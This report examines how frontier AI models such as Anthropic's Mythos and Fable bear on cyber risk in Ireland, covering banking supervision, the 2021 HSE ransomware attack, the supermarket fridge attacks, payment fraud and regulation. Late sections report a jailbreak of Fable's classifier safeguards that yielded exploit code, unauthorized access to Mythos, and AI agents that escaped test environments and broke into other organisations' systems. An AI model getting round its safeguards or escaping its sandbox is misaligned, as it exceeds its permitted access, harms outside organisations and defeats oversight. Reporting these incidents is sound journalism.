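- **Suppliers.** Banks must manage the risks from companies that provide their technology, and they remain responsible for services they outsource. EU authorities also oversee the most critical suppliers, such as large cloud companies.

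Banco de España thinks frameworks like this one rest on older assumptions about how fast attackers work, how much they automate and how many targets they can attack. It still considers the controls sound and would update the tests and response plans instead of writing new law. For example, the specialists who carry out the simulated attacks should be able to imitate criminals who use a model like Mythos.

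The interval between those attacks is harder to justify. AISI's Zero Energy network went from unbeaten to reliably beaten within months, so a bank that passed its test in 2025 would learn little from the result about attackers in 2028. The 24-hour notice is less of a problem because its purpose is to alert the authorities. A bank that waited for them before responding would be too late to stop an intruder who needs 29 minutes.

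The ESRB says regulation may slow the defence, because banks must test and approve changes before making them. But an untested change can do as much damage as an attack. In 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world, including some at financial firms. Buch's letter proposes a faster procedure for emergency fixes that still protects the stability of the system. Banks' contracts would require suppliers to act just as quickly.

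### Irish banks

The July letter applied to Ireland's largest banks, such as AIB and Bank of Ireland, because the ECB supervises them directly. The ECB's supervisory teams include staff from the Central Bank of Ireland, which supervises the smaller banks and many other financial firms. In its warning, the ESRB asks national authorities like the Central Bank to take account of the new models when they enforce DORA.

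Smaller firms may have the harder task. The ESRB points out that software licences, specialist staff and dealings with regulators cost small institutions nearly as much as they cost large ones. Elderson acknowledged that small and medium-sized banks would struggle to match the biggest banks' IT budgets, but did not accept this as a reason to do less.

In April The Irish Times reported SecurityScorecard's ratings of Europe's 100 leading financial institutions. The company grades institutions on factors such as how quickly they install patches and whether their networks show signs of malicious software. Ireland, Italy and Switzerland had the largest shares of institutions with a C. According to the company, a C-rated institution is about five times as likely to suffer a breach as one with an A.

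SecurityScorecard sells security ratings, so it benefits if people believe that its grades predict breaches. The national share for a country as small as Ireland can also change sharply. If four of the 100 institutions were Irish, a change in one institution's grade would move the Irish share by 25 percentage points. "Five times as likely" can also describe quite different levels of danger. If an A-rated institution had a 1% chance of a breach in a year, a C-rated one would have a 5% chance and would probably avoid a breach that year.

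The same report found that 7% of the institutions had suffered a direct breach, while 96% had been affected by one through a supplier. Because the second figure includes nearly every institution, the effects must often have been slight, and nobody can use it to tell a safe bank from an unsafe one. It does support the supervisors' concern about suppliers, because an Irish bank could have an A and still be unable to take payments when a supplier stops working.

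## How exposed the Irish State and the public are

Ireland's worst cyberattack so far hit its hospitals on 14 May 2021, when a criminal gang used Conti ransomware to lock computers across the Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs the public health service. The attack is the best Irish evidence of how a cyberattack on an institution harms ordinary people, but it does not show what models like Mythos can do, because they did not exist then.

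### Eight weeks inside the health service

In the official review, which the HSE published that December, the consultancy PwC traced the attack to an email with a malicious Excel file that reached an HSE employee on 16 March. The employee opened the file two days later. From that computer the attackers took over accounts with wide powers, spread to servers and hospitals, and copied data. They locked the files only after eight weeks.

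The HSE had several chances to notice the intrusion. On 31 March its antivirus software detected two tools that ransomware gangs commonly use on the first computer the attackers compromised. The HSE had set the software to report threats without blocking them, and nobody opened an investigation. The day before the attack, its security supplier warned of unhandled threats on at least 16 systems, and staff restarted the servers. At the Department of Health, which the attackers also targeted, security tools stopped an attempt to run the ransomware.

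The HSE switched off all its computer systems and disconnected its network from the internet to keep the damage from spreading. Staff immediately lost access to patient records, laboratory results and scans, including those the ransomware hadn't affected, and went back to pen and paper. Hospitals cancelled appointments, and some cancer patients missed radiotherapy sessions.

The government refused to pay a ransom, but six days after the attack the gang released the key to unlock the files. Even with the key, the HSE took until 21 September to unlock every server and restore 1,075 of its 1,087 applications. PwC thought recovery would very probably have taken much longer without it.

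By late 2022 the HSE had put the direct cost of the attack at about €80 million, or roughly €16 for each person in the State. It also estimated that the improvements PwC recommended would cost €657 million over seven years. Much of that is investment the HSE had put off for years, so adding it to the direct cost would be misleading. The HSE wrote to about 90,000 people whose data the gang had copied, and in late 2025 it offered €750 each to some of those who had sued.

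PwC found that no single senior person was responsible for cybersecurity at the HSE, which had about 15 people in security roles. More than 30,000 of its computers ran Windows 7, which Microsoft had stopped supporting in January 2020. The attackers used well-known tools and techniques and did not need a zero-day, so a model that finds unknown flaws would have helped them little.

The HSE had 57 days between someone opening the file and the attackers locking its systems, and it missed every warning. The AI-assisted theft of login tokens from more than 40 organisations took about 34 hours. A gang working at close to that pace could lock a hospital's files before anyone had read the first alert. AI could also help a hospital sort its alerts, but only if somebody acts on the results, which the HSE failed to do with its warnings in 2021.

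### The Irish NCSC's view in April, and whether it still holds

Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had read Anthropic's technical material when it issued its statement on Mythos, but it couldn't test the model. It wrote that "at present the advantage is with cyber defenders" because large technology companies were already using Mythos to find and patch flaws, and because there was no sign that attackers had a comparable tool for finding flaws without human help.

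That week the centre's director, Richard Browne, sounded less assured before the Oireachtas committee on AI. According to the Irish Examiner, he told members that "the technical frontier is leaping ahead every week" and that managing cyber risks to society was becoming "far more dynamic than we might like". His remarks are compatible with the centre's verdict, which covered only the present and came with a promise to update its guidance as things changed.

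The centre does not appear to have publicly withdrawn the verdict, but the reasons for it have weakened. Since April, attackers have used AI to help write exploits for previously unknown flaws, open-weight models have moved closer to the best closed ones, and the ESRB has concluded that attackers will probably gain more than defenders for now.

The April verdict depended on a gap between the tools defenders and attackers had. That gap has narrowed, though none of this proves that criminals have a tool as good as Mythos. An Irish organisation that still relied on the verdict in December would be taking a risk.

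The practical advice in the same statement has held up much better. The centre expected software makers to disclose flaws faster, which would strain organisations with legacy systems. It told them to list their equipment, patch in a disciplined way and check for components whose makers no longer support them. Seven months later, attackers hit organisations that had not followed this advice.

### Plans, laws and staff

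The Irish NCSC's *2025 National Cyber Risk Assessment*, the State's main account of its own exposure, predates Mythos. It ranks cybercrime as the top cyber threat to citizens, businesses and national infrastructure. That supports the Irish Times's decision to write about criminals when much public discussion was about Russia and China.

The assessment is mainly about systemic risk, the risk that trouble in one part of an essential service spreads to others and damages public health, the economy or national security. It groups the causes under an unstable international situation, changing technology and supply chains. The NCSC thought a successful direct attack on Ireland's critical infrastructure was relatively unlikely. It was more concerned that an attack on somebody else would harm Irish services, because attackers often don't care where a computer is.

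The centre wrote the assessment to inform the next national cybersecurity strategy, which was still in preparation when the assessment came out. The previous strategy covered 2019 to 2024. The assessment's recommendations begin with improving detection, the weakness that harmed the HSE most.

The main legal change is NIS2, an EU directive that sets cybersecurity duties for important organisations and for member states. The organisations it covers must manage their risks, including those from suppliers, and give early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours. Senior managers must approve the security measures and answer for failures. For the most important organisations, the maximum fine must be at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

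Member states had until 17 October 2024 to put NIS2 into national law. Ireland had published only the outline of a National Cyber Security Bill by then, and in May 2025 the European Commission sent formal warnings to Ireland and 18 other states. In his foreword to the 2025 assessment, the justice minister, Jim O'Callaghan, was still "bringing forward" the bill, which would also give the Irish NCSC a statutory basis. The bill's status in December 2026 is unconfirmed, so an Irish company can't safely assume that the new duties already bind it or that it has plenty of time to prepare.

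The bill matters for more than fines because NIS2 also lets national response teams scan the internet-facing systems of the organisations it covers, as long as they don't disrupt anything. Criminals can already run the same scans without waiting for a law. A small team could use such scans to find exposed equipment before an attacker does and warn its owner.

The State is also planning for military and political threats. In July, O'Keeffe (2026) reported in the Irish Examiner article *Draft cyber defence plan says Ireland is vulnerable to hostile groups* that Ireland faces "disproportionate" threats because so many data and technology companies have their European headquarters there. This concentration gives hostile states a good reason to take an interest in Ireland, but it is a weaker reason to expect more ransomware, since a gang that wants money can find badly protected firms in any country.

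Staffing limits what any of these plans can achieve. After the HSE attack, the government decided to expand the Irish NCSC from about 25 people to at least 70 over five years. The HSE alone works from some 4,000 sites, so even a team of 70 can't watch or repair the State's computers. It can spot patterns, warn people and coordinate the response to a major incident, but each hospital, council and company has to install its own patches.

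### The fridges

On the night of 1 November, attackers reset refrigeration equipment in shops across Europe so that it warmed the food. The Irish Times' *Supervalu removes frozen and chilled food from shelves at 13 stores* (2026) reported the next day that the attack had affected 13 SuperValu supermarkets in Ireland. That is roughly 6% of the chain's 220 or so shops.

SuperValu's owner, Musgrave, linked the incident to one brand of refrigeration equipment. Connaught Telegraph's *SuperValu stores affected by suspected cyberattack* (2026) reports that Musgrave stopped selling chilled and frozen products in the affected shops as a precaution but kept selling everything else, and that a large amount of fresh food went to waste.

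Attackers had done the same to about 700 French shops on 11 and 12 October. In one shop, they stretched a defrost cycle to eight hours and the temperature reached about 50°C. Martin (2026) reports in *France blames Iran for fridge cyberattacks, says some caused fires* that France counted at least 15 fires. The November wave reached businesses in at least 11 countries.

How the attacks happened is much clearer than who carried them out. Technicians adjust commercial fridges remotely through a management page, which the owners of these fridges had left open to the internet. Zorz (2026), in *Second wave of refrigeration cyberattacks hits European supermarkets*, quotes the security researcher Kevin Beaumont, who had confirmed that the November attackers used the same weakness as in October. Many of the units were no longer supported, and no patch existed. A Belgian installer said a thorough fix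 needed physical changes to the equipment as well as new software.

DomainTools Investigations' *European Refrigeration Systems Cyber Sabotage* (2026) puts more of the blame on default passwords and settings that owners had never changed. The security firm calls the method "trivial" because an attacker who gets in only needs to give the controller ordinary commands. Each explanation may be right for different machines. Either way, disconnecting the management page from the open internet would have kept most attackers out.

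Owners outside France had three weeks to switch to a secure connection, and most of the Belgian installer's customers did so after the French attack. In Sweden, the supermarket group ICA found that all 23 of its affected shops had connected their equipment outside the centrally managed network (Kitson, 2026, *European authorities probe ongoing attacks targeting grocery refrigerators*). A head office can have good security and still not know about a fridge that a local contractor connected.

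The food category in the NIS2 directive covers large wholesalers and manufacturers, but not shops that only sell to the public. A wholesaler's new duties might therefore not extend to a controller in an independently run supermarket.

### Who did it, and was AI involved?

*Irish and European authorities working together to investigate cyberattacks on supermarkets* (O'Keeffe, 2026) reports that in early November the Garda (Irish police) and the Irish NCSC were investigating whether the attack was a "test run" for later ransom demands or the work of a hostile state. A test run would be the kind of crime that the Irish Times explainer described, while a state attack mostly would not.

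On 9 November France blamed the October attack on Shahid Kaveh, a cyber unit of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. *France Blames Iran for Supermarket Fridge Hack* (Poireault, 2026) lists the evidence, which included internet addresses in Iran, traces of Farsi and methods consistent with the unit's earlier campaigns. But Martin notes that the French report does not address the November wave that reached Ireland.

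Two pro-Russian groups claimed responsibility in a video on 4 November. They gave no details that weren't already public, and DomainTools Investigations found no independent evidence to support their claim. Romania's cybersecurity director thought the attacks were unsophisticated and did not suspect that a state was behind them. Both waves exploited the same weakness, but this is only slight evidence of a common attacker, because anyone could have read about the first wave and copied it.

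Nobody has published evidence that AI played any part in the attack on supermarket fridges. An executive of the security firm Claroty said that AI helps attackers scan networks quickly (Coker, 2026, *Cyber-Attack on Refrigeration Systems Hits Supermarkets Across Europe*). Ronan Murphy, founder of the Irish security firm Smarttech, predicted that such disruption would happen again as AI makes hacking easier (Campbell, 2026, *Supermarket disruption will occur again as AI makes hacking easier*). These two, the only people who connected AI to the attack, sell or have sold security services, and they were speaking generally, not reporting findings about this attack.

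The attack on the fridges didn't require an AI model. Search engines for exposed industrial equipment have existed for well over a decade, and a default password is usually printed in the manual. An attacker could have used a model to search for exposed controllers or read their manuals, and investigators might never find out. The attack therefore does little to show that AI has raised the threat, but it is good evidence that some Irish targets can be attacked without AI. If AI does make it easier to search for such equipment, more people will find it.

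Another disruption that month needed even less skill. An emailed threat took the broadcasters RTÉ and Newstalk off air, grounded aircraft and caused military jets to be scrambled, according to *We are in a security ‘grey zone’* (O'Sullivan, 2026). The sender apparently didn't hack anything. The email worked because the authorities can't safely ignore a threat to people's lives.

### Almost daily attacks, and the weather

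On 3 November the Taoiseach (prime minister), Micheál Martin, called "almost daily" cyberattacks "very, very worrying" (*‘Almost daily’ cyberattacks are ‘very, very worrying’, warns Taoiseach*, The Irish Times, 2026). Nine days later the newspaper's columnist Emmet Ryan argued in *Panic over cyberattacks plays straight into the hands of those behind them* (2026) that panic helps the attackers. He accepted that hostile actors could leave Ireland in the dark, but thought it wasn't worth their time and considered the weather a bigger risk.

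The two views are compatible, because attacks can be almost daily while serious ones stay rare. According to the 2025 assessment, activists account for about 80% of recorded incidents in the EU, mostly by flooding websites with traffic, which rarely does lasting damage. A count that includes these incidents is little help in estimating the chance of another attack like the one on the HSE.

Recent history supports Ryan on electricity. Storm Éowyn cut power to about 768,000 Irish homes, farms and businesses in January 2025, and no cyberattack in Ireland has caused an outage close to that size. The argument about motive is also sensible where a state would have to spend months preparing an attack on the grid and then risk retaliation.

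It works less well for crime. The gang that locked the HSE's files needed only a large organisation that might pay, whether or not Ireland was strategically important. Whoever warmed the fridges probably picked a type of controller that 13 Irish shops happened to use. As the cost of an attack falls, more small targets become worth attacking. Past cyberattacks are also a worse guide to future ones than past storms are to future storms, because attackers get access to a better model every few months.

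The EU's cybersecurity agency took a middle position. It rated the threat to the EU as "substantial" and said the supermarket attacks had shown "gaps" in security (O'Keeffe, 2026, *Cyber attacks on supermarket fridges across Europe show 'gaps' in security*). Closing such gaps takes a list of equipment and an afternoon's work by a technician.

The French blood service shows how preparation can limit the harm even when an attack works. Attackers changed the settings of cold-storage equipment connected with three of its sites, but a separate monitoring system raised the alarm in time to save the stored products. A shop or pharmacy can get similar protection from a thermometer that doesn't depend on the fridge's controller.

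### How it reaches people at home

Most people will experience cybercrime as the loss of a service they use. Patients can't choose a hospital by how well it keeps its software updated, and shoppers can't tell who manages a supermarket's fridges. A second way to pay, some cash and a paper list of medicines make an outage easier to cope with. In 2021, such a list would have helped doctors who couldn't open their patients' records.

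Stolen data does harm more slowly. People can change a stolen password in a minute, but not their date of birth or medical history. A fraudster who knows that someone had a scan at a particular hospital in March can write a believable message about the bill. Writing thousands of such messages, each with the right details, used to take a lot of work. A cheap AI model can now write them in good English, Irish or Polish, and other tools can imitate a relative's voice from a short recording. People can no longer rely on spelling mistakes to spot fraud.

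Homes have a version of the SuperValu problem, because cameras, televisions, doorbells and routers often stay in use after their makers stop updating them. Murphy is right that anything with an internet connection is "hackable", but that doesn't help anyone decide what to fix. A home router normally blocks connections that start from outside, so a smart fridge behind it is harder to reach than a supermarket controller with its own page on the internet. The router is therefore the most important device to keep updated, and an old camera that its owner has opened to the internet is one of the worst to neglect.

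The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will make manufacturers responsible for security updates, normally for at least five years, but its main duties apply only from December 2027. Until then, buyers have to check how long a maker promises updates, and many makers don't say.

A few habits protect against a large share of these crimes:

- Turn on automatic updates, change default passwords, and replace a router that no longer gets updates.
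- Use a different password for each important account, with a second login check, starting with email, because whoever controls the email account can reset the other passwords.
- When a call or message asks for money or a code, end it and ring the person or company on a number found elsewhere, even if the voice is familiar.
- After a data theft, watch bank statements and consider asking the Central Credit Register, the State's record of loans, to add a notice of suspected impersonation.

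These habits don't depend on recognising AI, which most people can no longer do reliably.

### When a payment is stolen

Under EU payment rules, which Ireland has adopted, whether a bank must refund stolen money depends mostly on whether the customer authorised the payment. If a thief uses stolen card details to take €3,000 without the customer's knowledge, the bank must normally refund it by the end of the next business day after the customer reports the theft. If a fraudster instead persuades the customer to transfer the €3,000 to a "safe" account, the customer may lose all of it.

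| What happened | Who usually bears the loss |
|---|---|
| A thief used the card or account without permission | The bank, except for up to €50 in some cases |
| The customer gave a thief a code or password | Disputed: the customer pays if the bank can prove gross negligence |
| The customer was tricked into sending the money | Usually the customer, unless the bank recovers it or made a mistake of its own |

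Customers have up to 13 months to report an unauthorised payment but should do it at once, because they can lose the refund if they delay. Someone who disagrees with the bank's decision can complain for free to the Financial Services and Pensions Ombudsman.

AI may shift losses towards customers even if the total amount stolen stays the same. Second login checks make it harder for a thief to use an account without its owner, so thieves have more reason to persuade the owner instead. Language models and copied voices help thieves most with persuasion, and the law gives the least protection to customers who are persuaded.

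Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to check whether the name on a transfer matches the account receiving it, and to warn the customer if it doesn't. This catches a fraudster who sends a false invoice in a real company's name. It helps less when a caller has prepared the victim to ignore the warning. In November 2025, EU negotiators agreed that banks should refund customers deceived by someone posing as the bank, but banks will have a transition period before they must comply. The refund rule would not cover a parent tricked into sending money by a copy of their child's voice.

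## The debate over who may use such models and who sets the rules

When the Irish Times explainer forecast a national and international debate, one had already begun. Finance ministers and central bankers had argued about Mythos in Washington in mid-April, and the newspaper had published an editorial on regulation on 19 April. Fifteen days after the explainer appeared, the US government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models, and in December news came out that it had asked AI companies to pause some of their research.

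### Who gets to use the model

Anthropic kept Mythos from the public, which gave software makers a head start on criminals. But this also meant that a private company decided whom to protect first, and a bank that Anthropic did not choose had nobody to appeal to. In the report that The Irish Times reprinted, some European regulators and executives complained to the Financial Times in April that they lacked information about the weaknesses Mythos had revealed.

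European banks still got some of the benefit. They run many of the same programs as American banks, so when Microsoft or Cisco used Mythos to repair a product, banks in Dublin and New York could install the same patch. But a bank without access couldn't use Mythos to search its own software for flaws, and nobody else was going to do it. This is a serious disadvantage for a bank with a lot of old in-house code.

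Christine Lagarde of the ECB called Anthropic a good example of a responsible company but objected that no governance framework existed for such models. Her objection is more fundamental than a complaint about who was on the list of partners, because Anthropic's caution in April did not bind its competitors, or even Anthropic a few months later.

### A restriction that may have failed on its first day

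On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it and had used it regularly since. Bloomberg relied on documents and one unnamed person. Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) adds that the group reportedly did not use the model for cybersecurity purposes. Anthropic said it was investigating a claim of access through a contractor's systems, and The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the company had found no evidence of any effect on its own core systems.

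No known crime followed, but if the report is right, a few forum members got round a restriction meant to stop well-funded criminals. They used someone else's access rather than stealing the model itself. This matters because Anthropic can monitor people who use its service and cut them off, but could not do this to people running a stolen copy.

The episode also shows a problem with admitting more organisations, as some wanted Anthropic to do. Each new partner can protect its own systems, but it also makes the restriction less reliable for everyone else. As an invented example, suppose each organisation with access has a 1% chance in a year of letting an outsider in, independently of the others. With 50 organisations, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. With 200, roughly the number after Anthropic's June expansion, it is about 87%. Admitting Europe's banks might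 still have been worth the added risk.

### Fable 5 goes on sale, and disappears

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It had the same underlying model as Mythos 5, a new version of Mythos, but with added safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) observed that it had taken the company less than three months (in fact nine weeks) to go from considering such a model too disruptive for general release to selling one.

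The main safeguard is a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that check each exchange for signs of misuse. If a request seems to involve hacking, a less capable model, Opus 4.8, answers it instead. Anthropic set the classifiers to be cautious, so they also catch harmless requests, but they intervene in fewer than 5% of sessions. Selected defenders could use Mythos 5 without the hacking safeguards. Since anyone could now buy most of the model's abilities, the access dispute shifted to who could have the dangerous ones.

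Before the release, outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a prompting method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour, and found none. AISI made some progress towards one in a short test. Although 1,000 hours is a long test, a thousand users of a released product would spend that much time on it in one hour. Anthropic accepts that probably nobody can rule out such jailbreaks altogether. It aims to make them so slow and expensive to develop that it can spot them before anyone uses them widely.

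Three days after the release, the US Commerce Department required a licence to supply either model to anyone outside the United States or to any foreigner inside it. Anthropic had no quick way to check customers' nationality, so it cut off everyone, including Americans. Dean Ball, a former White House official quoted by LBC, told users to expect citizenship checks.

Accounts differ on why the Trump administration blocked foreign access to the models. An official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) said that another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, and that the models had to stay locked until the government had strengthened its own security. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Amazon's researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing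 how to exploit one. Anthropic then tried the same exploit task on eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all of them completed it.

If that is right, the government withdrew a product over something criminals could already do with cheaper ones. Anthropic had a strong interest in reaching this conclusion, but other researchers could repeat the comparison. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also interrupted ordinary programming work more often.

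Fable returned worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 had first returned to a group of American organisations, while Anthropic was still negotiating with the US government over international partners. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

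These weeks are better evidence of Europe's weak position than the original list of partners. In April an Irish bank needed one American company's approval to use such a model. By June it also needed the American government's permission, and an Irish firm that relied on Fable to find flaws would have lost access on a Friday night without warning. The US government has a legitimate interest in keeping dangerous tools from hostile states, but the order applied equally to hostile states and to users such as a hospital in Cork.

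By September the two-tier system had stabilized. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) describes Fable 5.1 as generally available and Mythos 5.1 as limited to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences.

### Can the industry regulate itself?

The editorial of 19 April called self-regulation "a dangerous myth". The Irish Times objected that Anthropic had barely involved regulators while developing Mythos. The Irish NCSC and its counterparts elsewhere in the EU had seen little beyond the published technical material. According to the newspaper, Anthropic said it did not need to go through the usual regulatory steps because so few companies had the model.

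The newspaper compared AI with banking, where light regulation preceded the 2008 financial crisis, and called for a globally coordinated system of checks. It also noted that groups funded by technology companies had raised $300 million to campaign in the US midterm elections against candidates who wanted stronger rules.

The comparison with 2008 is useful, but it supports a slightly different conclusion, that a law against self-regulation would not be enough. Banks had regulators before the crisis, but many of those regulators did not understand the risks the banks were taking. Whoever enforces the law also needs to be able to test the models, which almost no European authority could do in April.

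Anthropic does not defend self-regulation either, at least in public. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, provided they act under a law with a transparent, fair process based on technical facts. It objected that the June letter gave no details of the security concern. Later that month, it asked for strong regulation that would apply equally to all frontier model developers.

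One reason to be wary of that request is regulatory capture, in which the largest companies shape the rules to suit themselves. David Sacks, the White House's chief AI adviser, kept a licensing system out of President Trump's June order on AI because he feared this. Anthropic is drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker still has to do, and how easily others could discover it. These criteria are sensible, but the companies would be writing the test that governments might later use to judge them. On Anthropic's account of the facts, the Amazon finding would get a low score.

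A global system looked unlikely from the start. In April, some of the regulators in Washington doubted that governments would coordinate while they were at odds over the Middle East. The June order treated access to the models as a matter of American national security, which makes it harder to share decisions about them with other countries.

### Too early or too late

Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, also chairs the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial regulators. He said in April that its members would have to assess the threat from Mythos rapidly, but he was less sure when to make rules. He argued that rules that come too early may miss their target or distort how the technology develops, but "if you go too late things can get out of control".

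The EU's AI Act suffers from both problems. TNO recalls that Ursula von der Leyen announced it in 2019 and that it entered into force only in August 2024. Generative AI became popular in between, so legislators had to adjust the law while writing it. The Commission's power to enforce the rules for models like Mythos began two years after that, seven years after the announcement. By comparison, Anthropic went from withholding a model to selling one of the same class in nine weeks.

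Bailey's dilemma applies to rules that depend on predicting the technology. A law restricting any model able to complete a particular cyber range would have been out of date within months. The dilemma is less of a problem for duties that make sense whatever the next model can do, such as testing it before release, reporting serious incidents and letting a public authority examine it. Legislators can introduce these duties early with little guesswork and adjust the details later.

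TNO wants governments, researchers, regulators and companies to work together so closely that Europe can respond almost in real time. European institutions have rarely moved nearly that fast. TNO also wants them to build security into software from the start. This is the more promising half of the proposal, because it protects a program no matter which model is used to attack it or who controls that model.

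### Were the warnings marketing?

Sceptics still suspected that Anthropic was advertising its product, even after AISI confirmed much of what the model could do. The release of Fable gave them a better argument than they'd had in April. Anthropic had gained a great deal of free publicity by describing its model as too dangerous to sell, and nine weeks later it sold a version of it at less than half the price.

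But the restriction delayed Anthropic's sales to the public by nine weeks, and many paying customers complained that Fable's safeguards were too broad. A company interested only in attention would probably not have made its product refuse harmless work. Anthropic could also have been both sincere and seeking publicity. The publicity helped Anthropic whether or not the warning was sincere, so it is weak evidence either way.

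TNO's reply is better because it doesn't depend on anybody's motives. TNO argued that even if Anthropic had exaggerated, several companies were building similar models, and one of them would eventually produce what Anthropic described. That was a prediction in May, but by December OpenAI's models had beaten the hardest range at AISI, a government body, so even someone who distrusts Anthropic entirely has to explain those results.

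Irish Times columnist Jennifer O'Connell (2026) was unconvinced by the warnings about AI. In *AI warnings sound like a drunk on a street corner*, she complains that those who issue them never seem able to name a project or company to shut down, or a person to punish. The US government did name two models in June and stopped them, but Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. This response gives her complaint some support, although Anthropic disputed the evidence and the procedure, not the government's right to block a release.

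The complaint applies less well to the warning that prompted the column. A group of technology companies had urged everyone to adopt post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand attack by a quantum computer. That advice is specific enough that an organisation can find out which of its systems still use the older methods and start replacing those methods, whatever it thinks of the companies' motives.

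### What governments did

President Trump's executive order of 2 June let the government test the most advanced models before release, but only if the companies agreed. Ten days later his administration imposed the export controls on Anthropic. The official who spoke to Axios said the government had first asked the company to postpone the release, without success. Companies that have seen what may happen when they refuse have more reason to agree to voluntary testing. At the end of June Anthropic promised officials earlier access to its models and safeguards, staff to help with the testing, and advance copies of its reports on misuse.

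On about 23 June, according to Fadilpašić (2026) in *'Act now'*, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a rare public warning. The alliance predicted that frontier models would exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence. The Irish Examiner's *Urgent action needed on cyber threats* quotes its prediction that "the timeline is not years, it is months".

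That prediction has been fairly accurate about what the models can do, given the results on Zero Energy less than six months later. Its accuracy about actual harm is harder to assess. The Irish Examiner summarized it as saying that models able to bring down governments and businesses were months away, and no government had fallen to one by December. The agencies can see secret evidence, which gives their view some extra weight but also prevents outsiders from checking how they reached it.

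The Irish Examiner wrote that the world's leaders had responded little or not at all, and that there was no sense of urgency in Ireland or the rest of the EU. This criticism was too harsh on the financial supervisors, who had called banks together in May. It described governments more fairly, since several had issued warnings without saying what they would do.

In the EU, the AI Act gave the Commission its main new powers on 2 August. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that developers must meet rules on transparency and on reducing risk, and that the Commission can investigate them and fine them up to 3% of yearly sales.

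The first test of these powers concerns the companies' own conduct. During the summer, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing escaped their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. The Commission asked both companies for information in October. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or slip to January. The Commission itself said only that it was still assessing the companies' replies.

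The AI Act may not cover these incidents, because it exempts research. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute how far the Act extends. Bloomberg's sources thought the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The answer will matter beyond these two companies, because developers may have a new model for months before they sell it. If the exemption covers all their testing in that time, the EU can act only once the model is nearly on the market.

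The Act does not settle who gets access to Mythos. The Commission can penalise a company that manages risks badly, but that power does not entitle a European bank to use the model, and a fine would not have reversed a US export order. The Act also does not deter criminals, though it can make their work harder indirectly by making developers guard their models better.

### A request to stop research

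In December, The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA), which both protects American communications and breaks foreign codes, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography. Faisal (2026) adds in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* that the agency wanted any further work confined to a small team that would coordinate with it.

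*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that these two companies and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government that their models were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials worried that China might steal the work. It is unclear whether all the companies agreed to pause.

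On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that their researchers had independently found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They saw no immediate threat, and the weaknesses do not affect the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers.

A break in widely used encryption would be harder to fix than the flaws Mythos finds. A software maker can patch a faulty program, but if the mathematics behind an encryption method fails, every program that uses the method has to switch to another. Spies could also read encrypted messages they had stored years earlier. Ordinary thieves would be less interested in old messages than in payments and passwords, so for now the worry is mostly about states.

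VandeHei reports that the NSA reviews unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He compares this to a secret regulatory regime, but considers it smart and proactive. If he is right, the United States has had something close to a licensing system all along, even though an executive order avoided creating one.

It is easy to justify keeping the details of an unfixed weakness secret, but much harder to justify hiding the existence of the reviews or the grounds for a refusal. A European regulator can't learn from a decision it never hears about, and an agency that breaks codes may have an interest in leaving some weaknesses unrepaired. However, at the beginning of December the NSA published a warning and guidance on replacing vulnerable encryption, sooner than the companies had expected, which suggests that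 it gave weight to defence in this case.

### Ireland's part in the debate

Ireland's debate began in the Oireachtas in April, when the Irish NCSC told members that the abilities Anthropic described appeared to significantly change how people find and patch vulnerabilities. Ireland gained a larger role in July, when it took over the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU, where national ministers negotiate laws. The presidency chairs most of their meetings and influences what they discuss, but it does not control the Commission's investigations.

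The most visible initiative was an International AI Summit in Dublin on 14 October, where Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, gave the opening. The summit launched a European AI Innovation Month, which ended in Brussels on 17 November. The month's name suggests that the organisers wanted to encourage AI use at least as much as to control it. In an editorial that day, The Irish Times (2026) instead asked who controls the machines and called the questions raised by the technology's acceleration "real, serious and potentially existential".

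Other experts the newspaper consulted were more cautious. In The Irish Times' *AI agents are hacking government agencies. It’s ‘really scary’ for cybersecurity* (2026), published two weeks before the summit, experts described existential risk as still a "huge leap", while concern about what AI could do was growing. The distinction is important for readers worried about crime, because a ransomware attack on a hospital does not require AI that threatens humanity, and a debate about extinction can easily overlook weaknesses such as the hospital's old computers.

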